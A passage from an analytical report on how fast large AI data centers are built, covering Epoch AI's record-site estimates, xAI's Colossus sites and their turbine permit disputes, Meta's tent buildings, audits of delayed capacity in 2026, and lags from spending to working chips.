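Prometheus was late partly because of its power supply. In May 2026, a group of its tent-like buildings looked structurally complete, but the gas plant beside them was unfinished. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes infrared drone video from August 31 in which four of six tents had hot roof vents and the plant was running at about 69% of its capacity. Another 12 tents farther north looked finished but still lacked power, so satellite images of the buildings alone would have overstated how much of the site was running.

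The Abilene date could still change. Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings, so Epoch AI estimated November 1 by comparing photographs of Building 8 with earlier photographs of Building 3. The database listed both buildings as operating once that date arrived. The same thing seems to have happened at Prometheus, whose listed IT power rose from 471 MW to 676 MW at the end of November, matching the projection on the October page. The newest entries in the database may therefore be earlier forecasts that no new observation has confirmed.

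Projected completion dates further ahead have also slipped. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Wisconsin site to be fully operational by September 2027, but its *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now gives the second quarter of 2028.

### The record sites

The next table lists the largest known AI data center at each point since August 2024. The data come from a series Epoch AI published in June 2026, updated with later estimates where they exist.

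| From | Site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1, Memphis | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fayetteville | 388,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 471,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 686,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 |

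The June series also showed Prometheus taking the record in February and again in May 2026, when it reached 760,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI now estimates 419,000 for that May, so neither record remains in the data. The old figure was 1.8 times the new one. Epoch AI had expected its estimates for record sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value 80% of the time.

Epoch AI fitted a trend of 3.3-fold growth a year to the June series, a doubling of the record every seven months. It then randomly altered the data 1,000 times, within the likely errors, and 90% of the resulting trends fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year, or doubling times of ten and five months. The later revisions have barely changed the trend. The record grew almost 15-fold in the 27 months from September 2024 to November 2026, which is still a doubling every seven months.

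IT power at the largest site has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. The gap comes from better chips:

- doubling every 7 months: 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3-fold a year
- doubling every 10 months: 2^(12/10) ≈ 2.3-fold a year
- computing power per watt: 3.3 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 1.4-fold a year

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives the same figure for AI hardware in general, whose energy efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year. For example, the first stage of Colossus 1 had 25,000 H100-equivalents on 35 MW of IT power in August 2024, or 1.4 kilowatts each, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. Colossus 2 now uses about 0.84 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. If chips stopped becoming more efficient, the largest site would need 3.3 times as much power every year to stay on the same trend, so turbine and grid shortages would slow its growth much more.

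The trend may not last through 2027. If it continued to November 2027, the record would be about 4.5 million H100-equivalents. In June, Epoch AI expected a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to come fairly close, with 3.5 million. But in October Epoch AI cut the site's projected size from 3.7 million to 2.25 million, according to its *AI data centers updates*. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana is now the better candidate for coming close to the trend. The June series projected that it would reach 3.7 million around the start of 2028.

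### A Chinese site

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, gives a rough comparison with China. Crews began clearing land in October 2023, and the first AI building was running by June 2025, 20 months later. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* bases the June 2025 date partly on colored smears on the cooling fans in satellite images, which suggest that the blades were turning.

That is only four months slower than the first buildings at New Carlisle and Abilene. But by August 2026, 34 months after land clearing, Horinger had just three AI buildings with 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents, while New Carlisle reached 910 MW in 25 months. Horinger's Huawei chips also provide only about 40% as much computing power per megawatt of IT power as the chips at Colossus 2.

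Horinger's buildings have taken about two years on average from the start of shell construction to nearly full operation, while a similar Huawei building in Wuhu took an estimated 18 months. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts a larger campus, also in Inner Mongolia, at 123,000 H100-equivalents and 221 MW. Two or three sites are too few to show how fast China could build, especially if a shortage of chips gave Huawei little reason to hurry.

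### What the records leave out

These times exclude the developer's work before land clearing, which can take years. Abilene's first substation dates from 2022, about two years before crews cleared land for the AI buildings. A company starting from nothing would probably need longer than Abilene's 29 months to reach a gigawatt.

The sample also favors projects that succeed. Epoch AI includes a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of being finished. It concentrates on the United States and on sites that will have at least about 100 MW of IT power, though it accepts smaller ones abroad. In early December 2026, it estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Some large foreign sites may be missing, and readers can learn little from the building times about projects that stalled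 before construction began. SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting* describes a broader dataset of 886 campuses, but it too treats land clearing as the first sign that a project is serious.

The capacity figures don't show how heavily the chips are used. Thermal images can show that a building is hot, and SynMax has added drone flights to detect this heat, but heat doesn't show what the chips are being used for. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* also notes that one site may run many jobs at once or serve several customers, so the largest data center may not host the largest training run.

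## The fastest builds on record, from Colossus to tents

Most large AI sites take well over a year to start operating. In 2024, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, got its first large training cluster running in about four months. It later got the first part of a much bigger site running in under eight months. Other companies have since tried to match that pace. Better engineering explains some of the speed, but builders have also saved time by reusing old buildings, leaving out backup equipment and running generators before it was clear whether they needed permits.

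### Colossus 1 in Memphis

On September 2, 2024, Musk announced that xAI had brought 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs online, writing "From start to finish, it was done in 122 days" (Fortune, 2024). That implies a start in early May, which roughly fits the satellite images, in which Epoch AI first saw construction work, a new road, on April 24.

xAI began those 122 days with a building already standing. The *S-1/A*, a stock-market filing by SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, attributes the time to "repurposing the shell of an existing factory", though xAI has described Colossus as "built from the ground up". The appliance maker Electrolux had opened the factory in 2012 and closed it in 2020, according to Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*, a vendor's account. Musk had received quotes of 18 to 24 months for a data center, and xAI beat them partly by working on the building, power, cooling and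 computers at the same time.

The cluster also opened in stages. Epoch AI estimates that 25,000 GPUs were running by August 11. The supercomputing specialist Lockwood describes four halls of 25,000 GPUs each and mentions a rumor that xAI hadn't designed them to run as a single system. If the rumor is true, xAI may not yet have been able to use all 100,000 GPUs online in September for a single training run.

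Power was the harder problem. The factory came with 15 MW, according to Introl, while Epoch AI puts the IT power of the first 100,000 GPUs at 139 MW. Utilities told xAI that more power would take years, according to *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by Cleanview, which tracks data centers. So xAI brought in mobile gas generators and later added Megapacks, Tesla's container-sized batteries. At the peak, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines on the site, though its permit covered only 15.

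By May 2025 the local utility was supplying 150 MW from the grid, enough for most of the original cluster, and a second substation has since raised the total to 300 MW. xAI then removed most of the turbines, leaving 12. The temporary generators therefore probably brought the first 100,000 GPUs online at most about eight months sooner.

The date of the doubling to 200,000 GPUs is less certain. According to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*, the company has said the doubling took about 92 more days, which would put it in early December 2024. Epoch AI dates it to February 17, 2025, 168 days after the launch, based on Musk's statements and a report of jobs running on more than 150,000 GPUs. The company may have counted chips installed rather than chips in use.

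xAI later replaced some of what it had installed in a hurry. In September 2025 it was swapping air-cooled chillers for large cooling towers, and Epoch AI estimates that the site had about a quarter less computing power until November.

### Colossus 2 and the power plant across the state line

xAI bought a warehouse of a million square feet elsewhere in Memphis on March 7, 2025. By August 22 it had installed 119 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, concluded that xAI had done in six months what took 15 months at Abilene.

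That comparison is about cooling equipment, and the chips started running later. Epoch AI dates Colossus 2's first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors to around October 19, almost eight months after land clearing began. Abilene's first buildings took 16 months from the start of land clearing, so Colossus 2 was about twice as fast.

SpaceX gives a much shorter time for that cluster, 91 days. A 91-day period ending on October 19 would have begun on July 20, and a post by Musk in July showed some racks already in place. SpaceX probably timed only the installation of the computers and left out the months of site work.

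The warehouse had no substation or turbines beside it. xAI sends power to Memphis over medium-voltage lines from the site of a former Duke Energy power plant, which it had bought in Southaven, just across the border in Mississippi. xAI's turbines had met opposition in Memphis, but Mississippi's regulator let the company run turbines for up to 12 months without a permit. Many of the turbines came from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which rents out generators. According to Cleanview, Colossus 2 still had no grid power in mid-2026.

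The site was much smaller than Musk claimed. In January 2026 he called it the first gigawatt training cluster and said it would reach 1.5 GW in April, according to Teslarati. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that Epoch AI could find only 350 MW of cooling.

| Date | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| January 2026 | 239 MW | 278,000 |
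| April 2026 | 490 MW | 556,000 |
| June 2026 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
| February 2027 (projected in August 2026) | 1,531 MW | 1,824,000 |

These are Epoch AI's estimates, the latest of which is 1,475,000 H100-equivalents for November 2026. If the projection holds, Colossus 2 will reach 1.5 GW about ten months after the date Musk gave.

SpaceX reports nameplate compute draw, which is the number of installed GPUs multiplied by the power each can draw, whether or not they are running, and excludes cooling. By that measure, the two Colossus sites together had 1.0 GW at the end of March 2026. Epoch AI's estimates for early April total 830 MW, and installed chips that weren't yet running could explain some of the difference.

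### Meta's tents

Meta has changed its data center design twice to build faster. Its original H-shaped buildings used little energy for cooling but took two to two and a half years to build. A simpler rectangular design cut that to 12–15 months, and Meta is now aiming for six months with large tents, according to TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on the AI power crisis* (2026), a summary of an interview with Eliahou Ontiveros. Fast Company Middle East quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying he didn't want his staff to "take four years to build these concrete buildings".

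Meta calls the tents rapid deployment structures. Each has waterproof, puncture-resistant fabric over an aluminum frame, and the ones at Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio cover about 125,000 square feet each. Crews fit them with prefabricated power and cooling modules. Meta leaves out the backup diesel generators and some of the duplicate equipment that an ordinary data center has, according to Data Centre Magazine (2026). A power failure that wouldn't interrupt a conventional data center can therefore stop the chips. Meta already accepts some downtime at many of its AI sites, and a training job can usually resume from its last saved state.

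The tents also compromise on cooling. The chips need liquid coolant, but the tents rely on air cooling, so Meta places a unit called a sidecar next to the racks to pass heat from the liquid to the air in the hall. The building's cooling system then has to remove that heat from the air. This extra step makes cooling less efficient, but Meta can install sidecars quickly. The H-shaped buildings weren't a good alternative, because Meta had designed them to cool servers with outside air and they can't efficiently remove heat from liquid-cooled chips.

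Cleanview's founder said six of the tents went up in about two months, compared with two to three years for the campus's first five buildings, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta is so starved for AI compute* (2026). Shopifreaks is an e-commerce site reporting this secondhand, but Techstrong IT also cites Cleanview's permit records and satellite images as evidence of unusually quick construction.

But a tent can be finished before the data center inside it is running. These tents are probably the six in the infrared video from late August 2026, when only four seemed to be running. Permits show that work began in 2026, so those four took at most eight months to start running, and Meta may have met its six-month target for them.

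Meta can get a large cluster even faster by reusing data centers it already owns. It once assembled 129,000 H100s within months by emptying five buildings of their existing servers, according to Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*. The buildings already had power and cooling, but Meta could no longer use them for other work.

### A four-month target in New Jersey

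DataOne, a developer with no previous data centers in the United States, set out to build just as fast for the cloud company Nebius. In March 2025 it was aiming to deliver its first 50 MW in four months, using precast concrete and prefabricated equipment. Knuhtsen and colleagues compared DataOne's public promises with satellite images.

| Capacity | Promised in March 2025 | Estimated delivery |
|---|---|---|
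| 25 MW | July 2025 | about October 2025 |
| 50 MW | September 2025 | January or February 2026 |
| 100 MW | end of 2025 | about 25 MW running in mid-December |

Late deliveries delayed the project by two months, but the mechanical and electrical work caused a larger delay because it took far longer than the shell. In September an executive said the 50 MW building was about to be delivered, but an image from December 15 showed that half of its chillers still weren't in place.

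Counting from March, the first 50 MW took ten or eleven months. The published schedule allowed six months on the same count, so the four-month figure may be counted from a later date. Knuhtsen and colleagues still consider the build very fast by industry standards. The project was late mainly because its target was so ambitious.

### Where the time came from

| Site | Engineering | Reused assets | Lower reliability | Acting before permits were settled |
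|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | building, power, cooling and computers worked on in parallel | factory shell | mostly temporary power at first | more turbines than the permit covered |
| Colossus 2 | same approach at a larger scale | warehouse, power plant site, rented turbines | no grid supply to fall back on | turbines running under a disputed exemption |
| Meta's tents | fabric shell, prefabricated modules | existing campus | no backup diesels, less duplicate equipment | none reported |
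| New Jersey | precast concrete, prefabricated equipment | none reported | none reported | none reported |

Nobody has published how many months each factor saved, but the dates allow some rough estimates. Meta's change from H-shaped to rectangular buildings cut roughly a year from the building time, which probably shows how much design alone can save. The New Jersey site also relied mostly on engineering, and it took longer to reach 50 MW than Colossus 2 took to reach 239 MW. Part of that gap may reflect xAI's experience and money.

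Early use of the turbines seems to have mattered most at Colossus 2. Mississippi didn't issue a permit for permanent generators until March 2026. If xAI had waited for it, the first cluster could have started no earlier than about 13 months after land clearing, instead of eight. That five-month delay would have cut its lead over Abilene from eight months to three. The estimate is rough. xAI might have applied sooner if it had known it would have to wait, but it had installed none of the permitted generators by mid-May, which suggests that the wait could have been longer.

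Reliability is harder to judge. Epoch AI estimates that the Southaven turbines could support slightly less IT power in June 2026 than the chips could draw at once. That would leave no spare generators at full load, though chips rarely all draw their maximum at the same time.

Reusing a warehouse was cheap as well as fast. A draft of SpaceX's filing put the cost of Colossus 2's first two clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*. SpaceX removed that number before publication. The figure can't include the chips, and it may also leave out some of the power supply.

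### Pollution disputes in Memphis and Southaven

xAI got an air permit for its Memphis turbines in July 2025, about a year after its first mobile generators arrived there. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law firm, appealed the permit.

The larger case concerns turbines in Southaven. In April 2026 the NAACP, a US civil rights organization, sued xAI and a subsidiary under the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. It alleged that the companies had installed turbines without permits between August and December 2025, and that the site had at least 27 by April. The NAACP estimated that the turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, almost seven times the usual threshold for a full federal review. Stan (2026) sets out both sides' arguments in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*.

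The plant kept growing. Mississippi's regulator later confirmed 46 temporary turbines, and Cleanview counted 59 in images from mid-May. By October, Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) put the plant's potential emissions at more than 5,000 tons a year. Earthjustice represents the NAACP, and these emissions figures are estimates of what the plant could emit, not measurements.

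xAI's defense is that it relied on the regulator. In July 2025 Mississippi had told the company that the turbines needed no permit because they sat on trailers and would each stay less than 12 months. When the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut them down, xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them.

In June the US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that xAI's Grok model, which runs at Colossus 2, "supports mission-critical operations" (Morales, 2026, *U.S. gov't asks court to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against Elon Musk's xAI*). The court refused on October 19, ruling that the government can't on its own end a lawsuit that citizens bring under the Act.

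On October 30 Judge Debra Brown also rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She accepted that the regulator had told xAI its position but held that this didn't bind the court. She also held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's rules. SpaceX has not commented publicly on the ruling. The decision lets the case proceed without settling whether xAI broke the law (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026).

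Residents have separately filed a proposed class action over the plant's noise. xAI and SpaceX have asked the court to throw out several of its claims, saying they rest on "flawed legal theories", according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*.

Fines alone may not deter a company from building this way. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If a court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation for a full year, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion, slightly less than the $1.25 billion Anthropic has agreed to pay each month for computing power at the two Colossus sites. An order to switch off the turbines would hurt xAI far more than the fines would.

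### Can others build this fast?

These sites are famous because they were fast, so they are weak evidence of what a typical builder can expect. DataOne used many of the same ideas and took more than twice as long as it planned. Company figures also make the fastest builds look more exceptional than they were. SpaceX compares its 91 days with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100 MW data center on undeveloped land, but it probably started counting when a building was already in place.

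One limit on fast builds is the supply of large buildings with enough power nearby. All three Colossus buildings are former industrial sites, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. Large warehouses are fairly common, and Meta has used tents instead, but buildings with enough power nearby are much harder to find. Bitcoin mines are useful because they already have grid connections, substations and transformers, but their number is limited.

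The supply of rented turbines is limited too. xAI's orders made up 1,140 MW of Solaris's 1,700 MW order book in 2025, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues thought only about 425 MW was still available to rent. A second company could not have rented enough from Solaris to copy Colossus 2. Judge Brown's ruling also makes it riskier to run trailer-mounted turbines without a permit, at least in Mississippi.

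Experienced builders can probably finish the first phase of a site in 10 to 15 months routinely. The New Jersey project and Meta's rectangular buildings both fall in that range, and neither seems to have needed an empty factory or a disputed permit exemption. Builds of six to eight months will probably remain unusual until builders can get power that quickly.

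## How much announced capacity arrives on time

Data center developers announce far more capacity than they finish on schedule. In 2026, several research firms and banks tried to measure the gap. One warned that up to half of that year's planned capacity would be late, while another said its forecast had barely moved.

### The audits of 2026

The most widely quoted figure comes from Sightline Climate, which sells data on energy projects. In February 2026 it expected that 30–50% of the large data center capacity planned worldwide for 2026 would not be finished by the end of the year. *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) describes the sample as 777 sites of more than 50 MW announced since 2024. About 140 of them, totaling at least 16 GW, were due in 2026. Only about 5 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW showed no visible progress, and such sites usually take 12–18 months to build.

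If none of the 11 GW without visible construction arrived in time, 69% of the planned capacity would be late, but Sightline forecasts a shortfall of 30–50%. That means 8–11 GW arrives on time, so Sightline must have expected 3–6 GW from projects where it could see no construction.

In April Bloomberg published Sightline's figures for the United States. About 12 GW of capacity was due in 2026, but only a third of it was under construction, according to Futurism. Other outlets soon reported that half of the year's data centers were delayed or cancelled. But cancellations were rare in Sightline's data. In February it had counted only nine, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed*.

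In a separate audit that month with the satellite tracking company SynMax, the Financial Times compared SynMax's images of land clearing and foundations with public statements and with permit documents from IIR Energy, an industry research group, according to Network World's *Almost 40% of data center projects will be late this year* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that about 40% of US sites due in 2026 were at risk of being more than three months late.

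In May, Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Likely to Surge* (2026) assumed that developers would complete 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next year and 50% of the capacity scheduled for the next two years. Jefferies instead compared supply with demand, and found that 8.9 GW became operational in 2025 against demand for 21.1 GW, according to New Kerala (2026).

| Source | Date (2026) | Region | What it counted | Result |
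|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate | February | world | 16 GW due in 2026 at large sites announced since 2024 | 30–50% not online by the end of the year |
| Sightline Climate, via Bloomberg | April | US | 12 GW due in 2026 | about half delayed or cancelled |
| SynMax and IIR Energy | April | US | sites due in 2026 | about 40% at risk of being over three months late |
| Goldman Sachs | May | US | scheduled additions | assumes 40% miss the first year |
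| Jefferies | June | not stated | capacity that became operational in 2025 | 12 GW less than demand |
| SemiAnalysis | June | North America | changes to its own forecast for the end of 2026 | about 1% for the largest cloud companies' own sites |
| SynMax and IIR Energy | August | US | 37 GW due in 2027 | low 20s of GW completed |

Most of these firms sell competing data, and each gains if customers distrust the free estimates. SynMax told investors in *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) that delays were "quietly repricing your earnings outlook". SemiAnalysis, the main critic of the delay estimates, sells its own forecasts to investors and equipment makers. There are also fewer separate audits than there appear to be. In July, Patrizio's *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (2026) reported findings from a firm called Currence that exactly match Sightline's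 February figures, including the count of 777 sites.

### SemiAnalysis's objections

In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues argued that Sightline's list contained too many projects that nobody should have expected to come online in 2026. One was Data City, a planned 5 GW campus in Texas whose developer had promised 300 MW that year. Satellite images showed no work on the site. Another was a planned 400 MW campus whose developer was still looking for a customer when it announced that the first phase would come online in early 2026.

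A database can also overstate how much capacity a real project is due to deliver in a given year. Cloudburst, a site in San Marcos, Texas, has a planned capacity of 1.2 GW, but its developer promised only 50 MW for 2026. Some public estimates put the whole 1.2 GW in that year. A database with that error would have shown 96% of the capacity as late even if Cloudburst had met its 50 MW target.

Knuhtsen and colleagues also thought Sightline had missed a lot of construction. By their count, the two largest cloud builders alone had more than 5 GW under construction in the United States, not including buildings they lease from developers. Comparing counts of completed capacity gives this some support. Sightline counted nearly 6 GW completed worldwide in 2025, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, while Goldman Sachs counted 8.5 GW in the United States alone. Part of that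 gap exists because Sightline excludes small sites and those announced before 2024.

Their last argument is weaker, because a steady forecast can still be wrong. Over six months, SemiAnalysis's forecast for the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for the largest cloud companies' own sites and by less than 5% for leased ones. But SemiAnalysis discounts developers' promises before forecasting, so a project could open a year after its announced date without changing the forecast. Sightline measured lateness against the announced dates, so both firms could be right. Someone estimating future compute from press releases needs a measure like Sightline's.

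Sightline's analyst Olivia Wang told Latitude Media that delays were worst among smaller and newer developers. SemiAnalysis also links delays to such companies, which largely make up two of its three categories of delay. Established developers can be late too. QTS had announced nearly 5 GW since January 2024, and about a quarter of that was still under construction after the promised date at the end of 2025.

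### One set of deliveries, two shortfalls

Suppose developers have announced 18 GW for a given year. Of that, 10 GW comes from projects with land, power and permits, and the other 8 GW comes from projects that have only been announced. By December, 9 GW is running, all of it from the first group.

| What counts as planned | Planned | Delivered | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every announced project | 18 GW | 9 GW | 50% |
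| Projects with land, power and permits | 10 GW | 9 GW | 10% |

The measured shortfall also depends on how "late" is defined. Suppose every project opens exactly three months late and the promised dates are spread evenly through the year. Sightline's test counts the year's capacity that misses December 31, so it would show a 25% shortfall. SynMax's test counts only delays of more than three months, so it would show none.

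Each year's new capacity includes late projects from the previous year. If developers planned 10 GW for 2025 and 20 GW for 2026, spread evenly through each year, and everything opened three months late, 15 GW of the capacity planned for 2026 and 2.5 GW of the capacity planned for 2025 would open in 2026. That is 17.5 GW, only 12.5% below the plan, even though every project was late. A steady delay therefore reduces a year's new capacity by a smaller percentage than the percentage of projects that are late.

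Whether a campus counts as on time can depend on how the delivery promise was worded, as a disputed case in SynMax's April audit shows. The Shackelford County campus in Texas had a planned capacity of 1.4 GW and a delivery date in the second half of 2026. SynMax saw six cleared plots but construction on only one, and thought one building might be ready by the end of 2026 but more likely in 2027. Oracle told the Financial Times that all of its sites for OpenAI were on time. The developer had promised only the first building for late 2026, so the campus could be on schedule with most of its capacity still unbuilt.

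### Two late projects

Core Scientific, a data center operator, was preparing several sites, including one in Denton, Texas, for CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips. In its third-quarter 2024 results, Core Scientific planned to start delivering capacity by the end of June 2025. A quarter later, it added 70 MW to the Denton plan and reported permit problems. It also had to redesign some of the infrastructure because of changes to Nvidia's GB200 systems. It now promised CoreWeave 250 MW by the end of 2025.

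By mid-2025 the company was also blaming the weather and construction problems. Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that an exploding transformer was partly responsible. A satellite image from October 29 showed several buildings without chillers, and they concluded that the 250 MW would not be ready by December.

Denton already had a customer and buildings, so it was a much firmer project than Data City. Its delay had several causes rather than a single shortage: the customer's chips changed, the site grew, and ordinary construction problems used up the remaining time. The Nebius site in New Jersey was delayed in a similar way. Experienced builders can't avoid all of these problems, but they normally leave time for them in the schedule.

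The delay to Project Jupiter, the New Mexico campus that STACK Infrastructure is developing for Oracle, had more to do with permits. The public schedule called for construction to start in late 2025 and operations to begin a year later. The campus depends on gas, so it needed an air permit for its generators and a pipeline to supply them.

The air permit was the first obstacle. In December 2025, state regulators calculated that the two gas plants originally planned could emit up to 521 and 388 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, both well over the threshold for a full federal review. In March 2026, the regulators ordered a public hearing and postponed their decision from April to July. Switching to fuel cells helped with the air permit, but the campus still needed the pipeline.

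The pipeline was to carry 400,000 dekatherms of gas a day, enough to generate about 2.4 GW of electricity at 50% efficiency. Its builder, Transwestern, applied in January 2026 for fast-track approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate pipelines. In March the New Mexico State Land Office refused to let the route cross state land. In April FERC staff objected that the state's historic preservation office hadn't signed off. Transwestern didn't resolve the objection within the 30 days allowed, so in mid-May FERC began a full review, including a study of routes that avoided state land. Transwestern said no such route was workable.

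In June Oracle still expected to deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, while Knuhtsen and colleagues put first power in 2029. If their firm's later estimate that gas will arrive in spring 2027 holds, the campus will be roughly half a year late rather than more than two years. In October, *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) still listed the site among the delays the firm had identified. Knuhtsen and colleagues were right that the campus would be late, but their June estimate of the delay was probably much too pessimistic.

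### Local opposition and moratoriums

Organized opponents slowed the New Mexico project at several stages. In a Gallup poll, 71% of Americans said they would oppose an AI data center in their area, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying*. Residents worry about electricity prices, water use, noise and developers' lack of openness.

A moratorium is a temporary freeze on new approvals, usually to give officials time to write new rules. By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 states had introduced moratorium bills, and at least four Indiana counties had adopted moratoriums. Knuhtsen and colleagues found no data centers in those four counties and only early-stage plans. Maine's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium, but the governor vetoed it. Developers were planning less than 5 MW of capacity in the state.

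These measures mostly stop projects that haven't started. In Michigan, developers withdrew a rezoning request for a $1 billion data center after months of protest, and the township then adopted a six-month moratorium. Developers often try elsewhere after a rejection, and large companies hold land in several places for this reason. A rejection may therefore delay capacity by months rather than prevent it from being built.

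Opposition seems to have had little effect so far on projects already under way, though the evidence is mostly indirect. Knuhtsen and colleagues say it rarely slows a funded project once work has begun, with New Mexico an exception. According to The Register's *NIMBY pushback begins to bite US datacenter buildout*, the property firm CBRE reported that capacity under construction in the main US markets fell in the second half of 2025, its first fall since 2020, partly because of planning disputes. But construction was back at a record in the first half of 2026, according to Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*. In October Goldman Sachs judged that political opposition had barely changed the outlook to the end of 2027.

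The effect could be larger from 2028. About half of the US capacity due that year hasn't broken ground, according to Goldman Sachs figures in 中财网's *高盛预测2028数据中心电力需求激增近三倍* (2026). Virginia and Texas account for about 19 GW (36%) of the 52 GW expected. In November, Texas governor-elect Gina Hinojosa said she wanted to pause new data center permits until the state had laws to protect residents, Cailian Press reported. A freeze in Texas would affect far more capacity than a ban in Maine.

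### What arrived in 2026

The final count for 2026 isn't in, but the year will clearly set a record. In late November Goldman Sachs expected the United States to add 18 GW over the full year, about twice the 8.5 GW it counted for 2025. The same research put growth so far in 2026 at nearly 30%, or roughly 13 GW on the base of about 45 GW that Goldman Sachs' earlier figures imply for the start of the year. Both numbers can be right only if another 5 GW or so arrives around the end of the year, which seems like a lot, so a range of 13–18 GW is safer.

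| Forecast of US additions in 2026 | GW |
|---|---|
| Sightline Climate, with 30–50% of its 12 GW late | 6–8 |
| Goldman Sachs, May | 13.6 |
| SemiAnalysis, in its work on grid limits | 21 |
| Likely outcome | 13–18 |

Goldman Sachs's May forecast, which the American Public Power Association reported alongside the 2025 count, came closest and falls inside the range. SemiAnalysis's forecast was too high. Sightline's list was too short to predict the total, since it would have fallen below the range even if all 12 GW had been finished on time. But Goldman Sachs counts data centers of every size, so this doesn't show that Sightline was wrong about the share of its own projects that would be late.

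Goldman Sachs' figures also give a rough estimate of the share that arrives late. If its 60% assumption applied to the whole year, developers had scheduled about 23 GW for 2026. Deliveries of 13–18 GW would then leave 21–43% of that capacity late. This is consistent with SynMax's 40% and most of Sightline's range, though each firm used a different definition. Discounting a year's announced capacity by about a third therefore seems reasonable, with a larger discount for newcomers and for projects without visible construction.

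Even the most advanced sites can fall behind schedule. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote in October that many giant sites were on time, citing Abilene and Amazon's Indiana campus as examples. By Epoch AI's dates, Abilene was running four months behind Epoch's November 2025 projection, and the Indiana campus was two months behind.

The forecasts for 2027 are further apart. Goldman Sachs' October figures imply about 26 GW of US additions. SynMax expects completions in the low 20s of GW, because about 20 GW of the 37 GW on IIR Energy's list hadn't begun land clearing by August 4, and the median project takes 18 months from the start of clearing. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast more than 50 GW, apparently worldwide, and say that 40 campuses in advanced construction will deliver over 24 GW of it. Most of those campuses already have their outdoor cooling and electrical equipment,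 so they are much more certain than projects that have only been announced.

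## Company accounts: measuring the lag from spending to computing power

Analysts who forecast computing power from company spending need to know how long it takes for spending to produce working chips. The length of this lag depends on which events mark its start and end. It can start when a company announces a plan, signs a contract, pays, or receives its chips. It can end when a building has power, when the first revenue comes in, or when the whole site is in use.

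The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, shows how much the choice matters. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, dates the site's first delivery of Nvidia chips to June 2025. The dates for land clearing, first operation and reaching 1 GW come from Epoch AI. The table counts from calendar month to calendar month.

| Clock starts | Months to first operation (September 2025) | Months to 1 GW (November 2026, estimated) |
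|---|---|---|
| Land clearing, May 2024 | 16 | 30 |
| Announcement of Stargate, January 2025 | 8 | 22 |
| First chip delivery, June 2025 | 3 | 17 |

Abilene's lag could therefore be anything from 3 to 30 months. Counting from the announcement makes the lag look short, because crews had already been working at the site for eight months. The 17 months in the last row overstate the wait for a typical chip, because the chips for the last buildings arrived much later than the first ones.

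Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical 100 MW site in the United States takes 24 months to go from approval to first operation, and roughly another year to reach full capacity. Their estimate excludes the search for a site and the early permits.

### What a lag does to a forecast

If spending grows *g*-fold a year and the lag is *L* years, a company's current spending rate is *g*^*L* times its rate when it paid for the capacity opening today. With 1.7-fold growth and an 18-month lag, the ratio is 1.7^1.5, or about 2.2. A company now spending $100 billion a year would be opening capacity it paid for when it was spending about $45 billion a year. The ratio would be 1.3 with a six-month lag and 2.9 with a two-year lag.

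Chips and buildings have different lags, however. Suppose a company pays for buildings 24 months before a site opens and for chips six months before, and that chips make up two thirds of the cost. If the capacity opening today cost $100 billion a year, the company is now spending:

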